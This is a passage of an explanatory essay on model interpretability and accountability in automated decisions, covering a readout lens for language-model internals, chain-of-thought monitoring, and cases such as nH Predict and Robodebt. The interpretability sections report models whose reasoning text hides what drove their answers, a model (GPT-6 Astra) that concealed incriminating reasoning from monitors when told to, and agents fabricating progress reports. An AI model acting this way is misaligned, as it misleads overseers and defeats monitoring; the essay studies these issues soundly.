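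In one test, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" component for the "ant" component and left the rest of the activity alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The swap was important because a readout alone might show a word that plays no part in the answer. On 50 similar questions, swapping produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

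The readable part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but it seems to have a disproportionate effect on reasoning. On 90 questions with a hidden intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues split the activity representing that step into a readable part and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also stopped the remainder from influencing the readable part.

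Much routine processing bypasses the readable part of the model. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readout. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue it, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width although no number appeared in the readout. If a model used an applicant's postcode as routinely, the lens might not show it.

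The method has other limits. It can name only concepts that have a single token. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot interpret some of the later ones. It also produces a list of words without grammar, so a readout containing "debt", "brother" and "unpaid" would not show whose debt it was. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for safety checks but do not claim that it would reveal every plan a model might carry out.

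All these tests used Anthropic's models, so outside checks are valuable. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes one by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose parameters are public. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

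Nanda had reason to be cautious, because in 2025 his own team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Sparse autoencoders, like the transcoder, break a network's activity into features, and many researchers had hoped to put those features to practical use. The team tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from training. A plain weighted sum of the network's raw activity did better, and the team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Features that a person can name are evidently not always the best basis for a practical tool.

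### Reading the reasoning text

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. People can read it without special tools. The model takes this text as input when it continues, so the text is part of how it reaches the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the readable part of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, the model's scores on school maths problems held up substantially better if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once.

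But a model's reasoning text can leave out something that determined its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In the cases where the hint had switched the model's answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For hints presented as information from unauthorised access to a computer system, the figures were 41% and 19%.

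Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer hold. This kind of omission is still worrying for anyone who uses such a model to draft decisions. If a note in a welfare file reading "neighbour suspects fraud" led the model to recommend refusal, its reasoning text might discuss only the claimant's income and rent.

A model's later description of its own method can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by its two parallel paths, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done so, it described the school method of carrying the one. Dehaene and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers can have little to do with how it reached the result.

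Reasoning text can be incomplete and still help a supervisor check whether a model intends to break a rule, as long as the intention shows up in the text. Researchers call reasoning monitorable to the extent that a person or machine can detect such things from it. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing such monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

In its *Safety overview* (September 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. The accompanying safety document, quoted by Gizmodo, described the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". OpenAI added that the evidence came largely from tests in which its staff had told the model to avoid detection. In other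 tests, it said, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI had not seen evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so the admission is easier to accept than the reassurance. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Part of the public concern was about the model's design. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can run its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so more of its computation can happen without any text. According to Fortune (2026), the safety experts who objected feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.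 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### Would a good track record be enough?

People rely on many instruments they can't explain. A biologist may know little about optics and still have good grounds to trust her microscope. The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma apply this idea to AI in a position called computational reliabilism. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes it, researchers are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is usually right. Tests can establish that without anyone examining how the system works internally.

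Black hole imaging is a hard case for this view because astronomers can't visit a black hole to check the picture. Their telescopes collect sparse, noisy data that fit many different images, so an algorithm has to fill the gaps with assumptions. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* nevertheless argues that astronomers could safely use opaque models wherever other methods check the results independently, and would then have little need for explanations of the models. The paper's main concern is the simulations of hot plasma around a black hole that astronomers would use to train such a model. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, astronomers do not fully understand why those simulations succeed or fail, and even a readable model trained on them would have the same problem.

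A bank can partly check its model independently, because it finds out whether its borrowers repay. But it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The model's overall accuracy may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual applicants. Suppose 200 of 10,000 past borrowers were self-employed, and the model was right about 9,500 of the 10,000. It could still have been wrong about half of the self-employed borrowers, since they would account for only 100 of its 500 errors.

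Conditions can also change, so a model that a bank tested while unemployment was low may do badly in a recession. Reliabilists can answer that a record justifies reliance only under the conditions of the test, and that the bank should test again when those conditions change. But it is hard to know which changes matter. The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk would have passed further tests on records from the same hospitals, because those records contained the same pattern. The change that mattered was using the score to decide whom to treat first. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the score could have warned hospitals before any of them used it that way. People who can read even part of a model can therefore learn what to test.

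Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that there may be a double standard, since people also sometimes fail to give the level of explanation that critics require of a model. Psychology experiments on "choice blindness", cited by Dehaene and colleagues, support the premise about people. Participants choose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenter uses sleight of hand to give them the one they rejected. They often explain in detail why they preferred it.

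One reply is that giving a reason does more than describe what went on in someone's head. A loan officer who tells an applicant "I refused you because of your missed payments" has committed herself to that reason. Her manager can ask why she lent to someone with the same record last week, and can discipline her if the reason turns out to be false. The applicant can show that the payments were on time. These checks work even if the officer has poor insight into her own thinking, as long as she is held to what she said.

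It is less clear that anyone can hold a model to its stated reasons. Some evidence suggests that training can tie a model's words to its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on honesty and similar principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without interruptions, on progress reports about a software bug that an agent had fabricated. The average dishonesty score, assigned by a grading program on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that training had added, the score rose to 0.22. The test covered only 27 cases, and the method gives power to the developer who does the training. An applicant who catches a model in an inconsistency still needs a person at the bank who will answer for it.

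Demanding a full account of a model's computation therefore does seem to be a double standard, because nobody gives one for a human brain. But an organisation must still give reasons that it will defend and apply to the next case.

### What an accurate reading would leave unknown

If researchers could one day read any model as easily as the three-parameter loan model, our applicant could see exactly how the bank's model calculated her score. She still could not tell whether the bank would lend to her, because the threshold is not in the model. She also could not tell whether refusing people with a 23% risk is a reasonable policy.

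The same gap appears when a language model drafts a recommendation for a welfare caseworker. A perfect reading of the model would show that a neighbour's suspicion tipped the draft towards refusal, even if the model's written reasoning never mentioned it. An investigator would still have to look at what the caseworker did to find out whether she had decided to refuse before opening the draft, or had signed it without reading the file.

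## How a score becomes a decision

Whether the caseworker read the file is only one of the things an investigator would need to establish. Earlier choices determine which cases reach her, what she sees on her screen and what happens to her if she disagrees with it. A typical decision pathway has nine steps:

| Step | Who usually chooses | Where a record might be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to predict | Managers and developers | Design document or contract |
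| Data and labels | Developers | Description of the dataset |
| Fitting the model | Training program, within settings that developers pick | Training log, saved versions |
| Threshold | Managers or the supplier | Minutes, or one line in a settings file |
| Display | Interface designers | Old versions of the screen |
| Reviewer's response | Loan officer, nurse, caseworker | Case notes |
| Staff targets | Managers | Performance plans |
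| Action | Whoever has authority to sign | Letter to the person affected |
| Appeal | The person affected, then a reviewer or judge | Ruling |

One American case provides public evidence about nearly all of them. nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this kind of care for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of those insurers, bought naviHealth in May 2020. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to refuse payment for care. UnitedHealth denies this.

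### Choosing what to predict

A model can learn to predict only what someone has recorded. Often nobody has recorded what the organisation wants to know, so the model's developers choose a substitute.

In the best-known example, hospitals in the United States used a commercial model to select patients for a programme that gave extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a convenient measure because it appears in every billing file and sicker people tend to cost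 more.

However, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the model gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme, and at that cut-off Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

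The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about as accurately for Black patients as for white ones. An engineer who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have found little wrong. When the researchers and the developer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

nH Predict has a similar gap between what it predicts and what a reader might think it predicts. It estimates how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Obermeyer made this point to two reporters from STAT, a health news organisation, whose investigations appear together on the Pulitzer Prize website. As he told Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, "length of stay is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether a patient has family at home and whether she can afford to pay when her insurance stops.

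Past stays may have been too short for some patients and too long for others. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth, said many patients used to spend 20 days in a nursing home because Medicare's rules allowed it. But a reader can easily mistake the report's "estimated length of stay" for a medical finding.

### Choosing the data and fitting the model

Developers also decide whose records to include and how to label them. A bank that predicts default has to define it. A borrower who fell 45 days behind and then repaid everything counts as a defaulter under a 30-day limit but not under a 90-day one. In the training data, each label is only a one or a zero, so an engineer who joins the bank later may not know that anyone had to choose a limit.

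According to Ross and Herman, nH Predict compares each new patient with a database of 6 million earlier ones, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. naviHealth said that the database covered other Medicare Advantage members and included their location and "social vulnerability", but declined to describe its sources further. A patient who left after 20 days because she had recovered has the same recorded length of stay as one who left after 20 days because her money had run out. If the estimates shorten patients' stays and naviHealth adds those stays to the database, later estimates could also be lower. No public evidence shows whether this has happened.

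The training program then sets the parameters, but developers tell it what kind of error to minimise. Suppose ten similar patients stayed for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 20, 25 and 40 days. If the program minimises the squared error, its best single estimate is the mean, 16.6 days. If it minimises the absolute error, the best estimate is the median, 13 days. Both choices are standard. A developer who switched between them would move the estimated discharge date by more than half a week, perhaps by changing only one word in the training code.

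Neither number measures how much patients vary. Four of the ten stayed longer than 16.6 days, and one stayed more than twice that long. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told Ross and Herman that she expected the neediest patients to suffer when an insurer acts on such an estimate, and pointed out that nobody can know at admission what will happen later. Ross and Herman found no published study of how well nH Predict performs in practice.

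### Setting the threshold

Where an organisation should set its threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes.

Suppose a hospital's model gives the probability p that a patient will deteriorate at home unless a nurse calls her. A call to a patient who would have been fine is a false alarm and costs C_false. Failing to call a patient who then deteriorates is a miss and costs C_miss. If the nurse calls, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the call was unnecessary only if the patient would have been fine. If the nurse doesn't call, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Calling is the cheaper option when

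(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so the nurse should call when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 300 score above 0.1 and 40 score above 0.5. The 260 patients between the two thresholds get a call under the first ratio but not the second, so whoever chose the ratio decided their cases without seeing them.

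Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold of t implies a miss costs (1 − t)/t times as much as a false alarm. For the bank, a miss is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false alarm is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. With its threshold at 0.20, the bank treats a default as four times as costly as losing a good customer, and at 0.25 as three times as costly. The bank's managers set this ratio when they choose a threshold, even if they have never discussed it.

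The rule depends on some demanding assumptions. The scores have to be accurate probabilities, so that about one in ten patients who score 0.1 would deteriorate. A missed emergency has to be equally bad for every patient, and so does an unnecessary phone call. The hospital also needs enough nurses to make the calls. If they have time for only 40, the hospital will probably call the 40 patients with the highest scores, and the threshold will be 0.5 because of its staffing budget. It will then be treating a missed emergency as no worse than an unnecessary call, even if nobody there believes that.

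The formula also doesn't determine whose losses to count. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how CVS, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, tested a predictive model for requests to admit patients. A version built to "Maximize Approvals" jeopardised profits because it approved too many requests that CVS thought it should deny. If an insurer counts only its own money, an unnecessary stay is expensive, while a wrongful refusal costs it little unless the patient appeals.

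nH Predict gives a number of days rather than a probability, so the nearest thing to a threshold is the date on which someone reviews whether the patient still qualifies. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company acknowledges that its staff use the tool to help set these dates, though it says that the schedule ultimately rests on their clinical judgement. Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the tool projected. A patient whose estimate is 13 days then faces the question earlier than one whose estimate is 16.6, even if they are equally ill.

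### What the reviewer sees and does

The bank's software could show the loan officer the same result as 0.23, "high risk" or "refuse". An officer who sees only "refuse" can't tell that the applicant was 0.03 above the cut-off, and so has less reason to open the file.

According to Ross and Herman, nH Predict produces a six-page report that includes an estimated length of stay and a "target discharge date". A target, unlike an estimate, is something staff are supposed to achieve. Patients may not see either. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin for free, said she often found the report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself.

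Two groups of naviHealth employees respond to the output. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients through their stay. They can approve further care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to a medical director, a licensed doctor who can end coverage. In its February 2026 filing, UnitedHealth reported about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays, 460 reviewers for requests made before admission, and 122 medical directors.

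The company's central defence is that only these doctors refuse coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. Its lawyers also told the court that medical directors had never relied on nH Predict to refuse a request made before admission. They cited a sworn passage in which Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice-president, explains that from 2019 until May 2023, under the workflow for nursing-home requests, reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a case to a medical director. She does not say there whether the directors relied on the reports. Elsewhere in her declaration she states, in the present tense, that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care.

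In at least one case, a medical director did cite the tool's number. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, went into a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder, and nH Predict estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer issued its refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited this figure and asserted that she had recovered too much to still qualify, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from that month record that she was in severe pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

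Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client. The refusal shows that a doctor's stated reasons could include an estimate, but it isn't evidence of UnitedHealth's own practice, because it came a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. It also doesn't show whether the doctor would have reached the same conclusion without the estimate. Finding that out would take a record of her view before she saw the estimate, or a comparison with doctors who never saw it.

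In 2021, naviHealth's own coordinators complained in internal messages that medical directors were refusing further care for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A signed refusal does not show whether the doctor read the whole file. A senior naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

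### Staff targets

A reviewer who is free to disagree with a model may still have good reason not to. Ross and Herman obtained internal documents in which naviHealth set a performance goal for its case managers (also called coordinators). In 2022, they had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the total days that nH Predict projected, and in 2023 naviHealth tightened the limit to less than 1%.

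The target applied to the total across all of a case manager's patients. If the tool projected 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for 101 days between them. Suppose it projected ten days for each, and one needed 20. The other nine would have 81 days to share, so on average each would have to leave a day earlier than projected.

Short stays also counted towards the total in 2023, so a patient who became so ill that she returned to hospital after three days would have made the target easier to meet.

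Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. She and two other former case managers said the doctors refused most of their requests to extend a stay. A training document suggested replies to nursing homes that resisted a discharge. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, the case manager could say the projection came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

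UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients. But a limit on the total still affects individual patients, as the case of the patient who needs 20 days shows. How strong the pressure was depends on how often managers excused a miss, and the evidence on that so far is mainly former employees' accounts and the company's denials.

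A patient's coverage continues as long as her case manager keeps approving it, and a doctor considers ending it only when the case manager refers the case. Giving case managers a target for length of stay can therefore increase referrals without changing how the doctors work. The patient's family then receives a letter based on the decision of a doctor who may have had no target. UnitedHealth overlooked this when it argued in court that the case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because case managers cannot refuse coverage.

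### Stopping payment and hearing the appeal

Before the insurer stops paying, the patient receives a standard notice that her coverage is ending. She gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals. By then she has to choose between leaving and paying for care that may never be reimbursed.

Medicare allows five levels of appeal, but a successful appeal does not prevent another refusal. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor, was recovering from brain surgery in 2022 when naviHealth began issuing refusals. His wife told Ross and Herman that she won two appeals, lost a third within days, and took him home with a fever. He was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis.

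The most widely repeated statistic about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. The lawsuit alleges that insurers or adjudicators reversed about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed, and that fewer than one in 500 patients appealed (Cofone, *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*). If there were 10,000 refusals and patients appealed one in 500, 18 of the 20 appeals would succeed, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980 refusals. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case most of the unchecked refusals could have been correct. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. The true error rate could be far below 90% or close to it, and these two figures aren't enough to tell which.

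*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, says federal investigators found that Medicare Advantage plans reversed 97% of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had processed. This finding has the same limitation, but it does suggest that something was wrong with the first round of decisions, since an insurer that had applied the rules correctly would not expect to reverse nearly every refusal that was appealed.

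According to the Senate report, UnitedHealth's insurance arm in 2020 refused 10.9% of requests to approve post-hospital care before it began. The share rose to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing homes, the 2022 rate was nine times the 2019 rate. These figures exclude cases like those of Walter and Bent, who were already in nursing homes when payment stopped. The company was also introducing several kinds of automation over the same period. According to the minutes of one internal meeting, a different model had made reviews faster and increased refusals, and the increase was due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The subcommittee's staff did not establish whether the refusals came from technology or human discretion, but called the data troubling either way.

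An appeal also covers only part of the pathway. The judge in Walter's case could decide whether she still needed care in June 2019, but had no occasion to ask why naviHealth predicted past lengths of stay or how it timed its reviews. Companies can learn from appeals in ways that do not help patients. According to the Senate report, a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals they would win. Such predictions could help the company withdraw bad refusals early, or concentrate on refusals that nobody would contest.

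### Simple arithmetic with an untraceable pathway

Opacity of the pathway does not even require a learned model. Crossing the two kinds of opacity gives four combinations:

| | Pathway easy to trace | Pathway hard to trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Computation easy to read** | Three-parameter loan model at a bank that minutes its threshold and logs every override | Robodebt |
| **Computation hard to read** | Neural network at a hospital that logs each alert, who saw it and what she did | Language model that drafts welfare refusals, which staff sign without recording whether they read the file |

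Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, used between 2015 and 2019, for finding people who had supposedly claimed too much in benefits. Its central calculation divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It then compared the result with the earnings the person had reported to the benefits agency for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then spent six months unemployed and on benefits, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. Before the scheme, an official would usually have looked into the mismatch, perhaps by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, she had to find old payslips and prove the calculation wrong.

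In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount.

Anyone could have checked the division, but it was much harder to find out who had decided that an average was good enough evidence of a debt, and what they knew at the time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel ministers and officials to testify, worked on this for almost a year. Its *Report* (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law, and that the proposal to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention it. A better explanation of the arithmetic would have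 helped recipients contest their debts, but would not have revealed any of this.

nH Predict is harder to place in the table. Looking up similar patients and averaging their stays could be fairly easy to follow, but naviHealth has not published enough for outsiders to know how its tool does this. Its pathway was certainly hard for patients to trace.

### Examining a system without reading its code

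In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that calling systems inscrutable too easily excuses the people who run them. Kroll holds that no system is wholly inscrutable, because someone chose it for a purpose and must have had reasons to think it adequate. Investigators can ask what it was designed to do and why its developers preferred that design to the alternatives. They can also compare its inputs, outputs and effects with its stated goals. If an organisation cannot explain why it considered a system fit for use, Kroll would call deploying it malpractice, however complex the system is.

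The study of the hospital model supports Kroll. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with patients' health records and traced it to a design choice, without having to interpret the model's parameters. But they needed the scores, bills and medical records of nearly 50,000 people, which a patient with a grievance does not have. Kroll would agree that this lack of access is the real obstacle, since he attributes opacity to unequal power between those who control a system and those it affects.

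Kroll's argument is less convincing as an account of the computation itself. A developer can document every design choice and test the results carefully, and still not know what the model will do in a situation the tests did not cover. Kroll admits that learned models are hard to understand mechanically, and suggests that developers run experiments or collect new data. This is good advice, but, as with the pneumonia model, it helps only with problems someone thinks to test for.

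In a dispute about who made a decision, records of how it was reached may matter more than code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) made roughly this distinction. Most of the patients' claims had already failed because federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining claim was for breach of contract, based on UnitedHealth's promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

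Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to gain from it and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions. She also ordered it to produce material on:

- policies and training for nursing-home claims, going back to 2017
- performance reviews and discipline of coordinators and medical directors
- savings that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
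- oversight of the tool by the company's internal AI Review Board
- the names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients.

She did not require it to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded they were relevant to a contract claim.

This is a sensible division if the question is whether doctors made the decisions, but it leaves the patients less able to show that the estimates were too short, or shorter for some groups than for others. Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that outsiders could detect such problems from performance figures alone, such as refusal rates for different groups and the share of refusals reversed on appeal. Refusal rates would certainly help. The reversal figures, however, don't show how many of the 9,980 unchecked refusals were wrong. To estimate that, independent doctors would have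 to review a random sample of them. UnitedHealth had offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of patients, but to help identify witnesses.

The documents have been slow to arrive. Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the judge had extended the original 30 March deadline by a month. On 4 May, the court's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave the company a brief extension that the plaintiffs had agreed not to oppose. Later that month, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can go ahead on behalf of patients nationwide.

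Some of the evidence may not exist. Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth, swore in a declaration that the company's personnel records don't include managers' notes and generally don't include informal reprimands. A dismissal may appear only as a code meaning "involuntary". If a supervisor told a case manager to bring her numbers down and she stopped asking for extensions, her personnel file might not mention the conversation.

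## Who decides when a person and a model share a decision

A supervisor's private word with a case manager changes how strongly a signature shows that the person signing exercised judgement. Judgement means weighing the particulars of a case in a way that could have led to a different outcome. A caseworker who signs a refusal may have done that, or she may have had no realistic chance to. Whether she had that chance depends partly on whether she or the model goes first, what happens if she does nothing, and what she has the power to stop.

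| Arrangement | Who goes first | If the person does nothing | What she can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice before her own view | Model | The case waits | Any case |
| Advice after her own view | Person | The case waits | Any case |
| Approval of each case | Model, which drafts the decision | The case waits | Any case |
| Monitoring | Model, which acts | The model's decision takes effect | Cases she notices in time |
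| Learning to defer | Model, which sorts the cases | Only the cases passed to her wait | Only the cases passed to her |

### Advice before or after

A loan officer who sees a model's score of 0.23 before she opens the file may look for the missed payments and skim past the letter about a pay rise. Psychologists call this anchoring. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending and then notices mainly the facts that fit it. One remedy is to withhold the model's output until the person deciding has reached their own view. Fogliato (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders in radiology and found that asking for a provisional decision first did not lengthen the task.

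Breast-screening software in Germany gives the model's assessment before the radiologist's on some scans and after it on others. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 119 radiologists who could choose whether to use the software for each scan. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If the model rates a scan as highly unsuspicious, the software tags it "normal" before the radiologist opens it. If the model rates a scan as highly suspicious, the software shows nothing until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, and raises an alert only if the radiologist found nothing wrong.

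At least one radiologist used the software for each of 260,739 women. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Because the radiologists had already committed to a judgement before the alert appeared, these figures show how often the model changed a radiologist's mind.

The "normal" tag leaves no such record. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with no classification, but the tagged scans were presumably easier, so the times don't show how much the tag influenced anyone. Radiologists did send 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged cases for further discussion, but for more than half of the women in this group only one of the two radiologists used the software, so some of those cases may have been sent by a radiologist who never saw the tag.

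### Approval and monitoring

A caseworker has the same formal power to reject a model's decisions whether she must approve each one or only monitors the system, but the results differ when she is absent. Suppose the model drafts 200 benefit refusals a day and she is off sick for one day. If the office requires her approval, that day's letters wait until she returns, whereas if she only monitors the system, they go out to 200 families without anyone having read them.

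When a person has to approve a model's decisions, they queue up and she is under pressure to clear them. If she monitors the model instead, she has to stay alert while almost nothing goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that a job such as overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the German software had closed every "normal" case without a radiologist. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without the software, compared with the 17.6% they observed. But doctors found cancer in 20 of the women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and no radiologist would have caught those cancers at screening. A hospital could reasonably accept that loss to save time, but its managers would be making the decision for those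 women in advance.

A person's power to intervene also depends on her job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers. Someone in the real-time layer can correct a single output, developers in the systemic layer can retrain or redesign the model, and compliance officers can force them to. A loan officer can approve an applicant the model rejected, but she can't change the model's threshold. If the model keeps misjudging self-employed people, she can override it case by case, but only the developers can fix the fault. They may never hear about it unless the bank collects the reasons for overrides.

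### In the loop, on the loop

People often describe approval as keeping a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" can intervene but doesn't have to, as in monitoring. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the decision systems now in common use contain no such loop.

The image of a "human in the loop" has been traced to early diagrams of remotely operated machines. In these, a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions back to a motor or other moving part. Engineers can extend that circuit to include a person, who reads the display and adjusts the controls. A loan decision has no such circuit. The information comes from the applicant, her employer and a credit agency, and the result goes out in a letter.

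Wilson and colleagues also think the phrase confuses control with information. Someone who says "keep me in the loop" wants to hear what is happening and doesn't normally expect to act on it. An organisation can therefore claim to have humans in the loop when its staff are only told what the system did. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing".

They allow one exception, for systems that continually learn from people's corrections, but say these systems are far from ready for consequential decisions and were never designed as oversight. The exception may also cover a bank that retrains its model on repayment records, since the results then affect later decisions. But this feedback takes months and goes through the engineers, so it gives the loan officer no more control over today's applicant. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions,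 and what evidence there is of that effect.

### Passing hard cases to a person

A model can also decide some cases and leave the rest to a person. The simplest method uses two thresholds. The bank might automatically lend to applicants who score below 0.15, automatically refuse those above 0.30, and send everyone in between to a loan officer, including our applicant, who scored 0.23.

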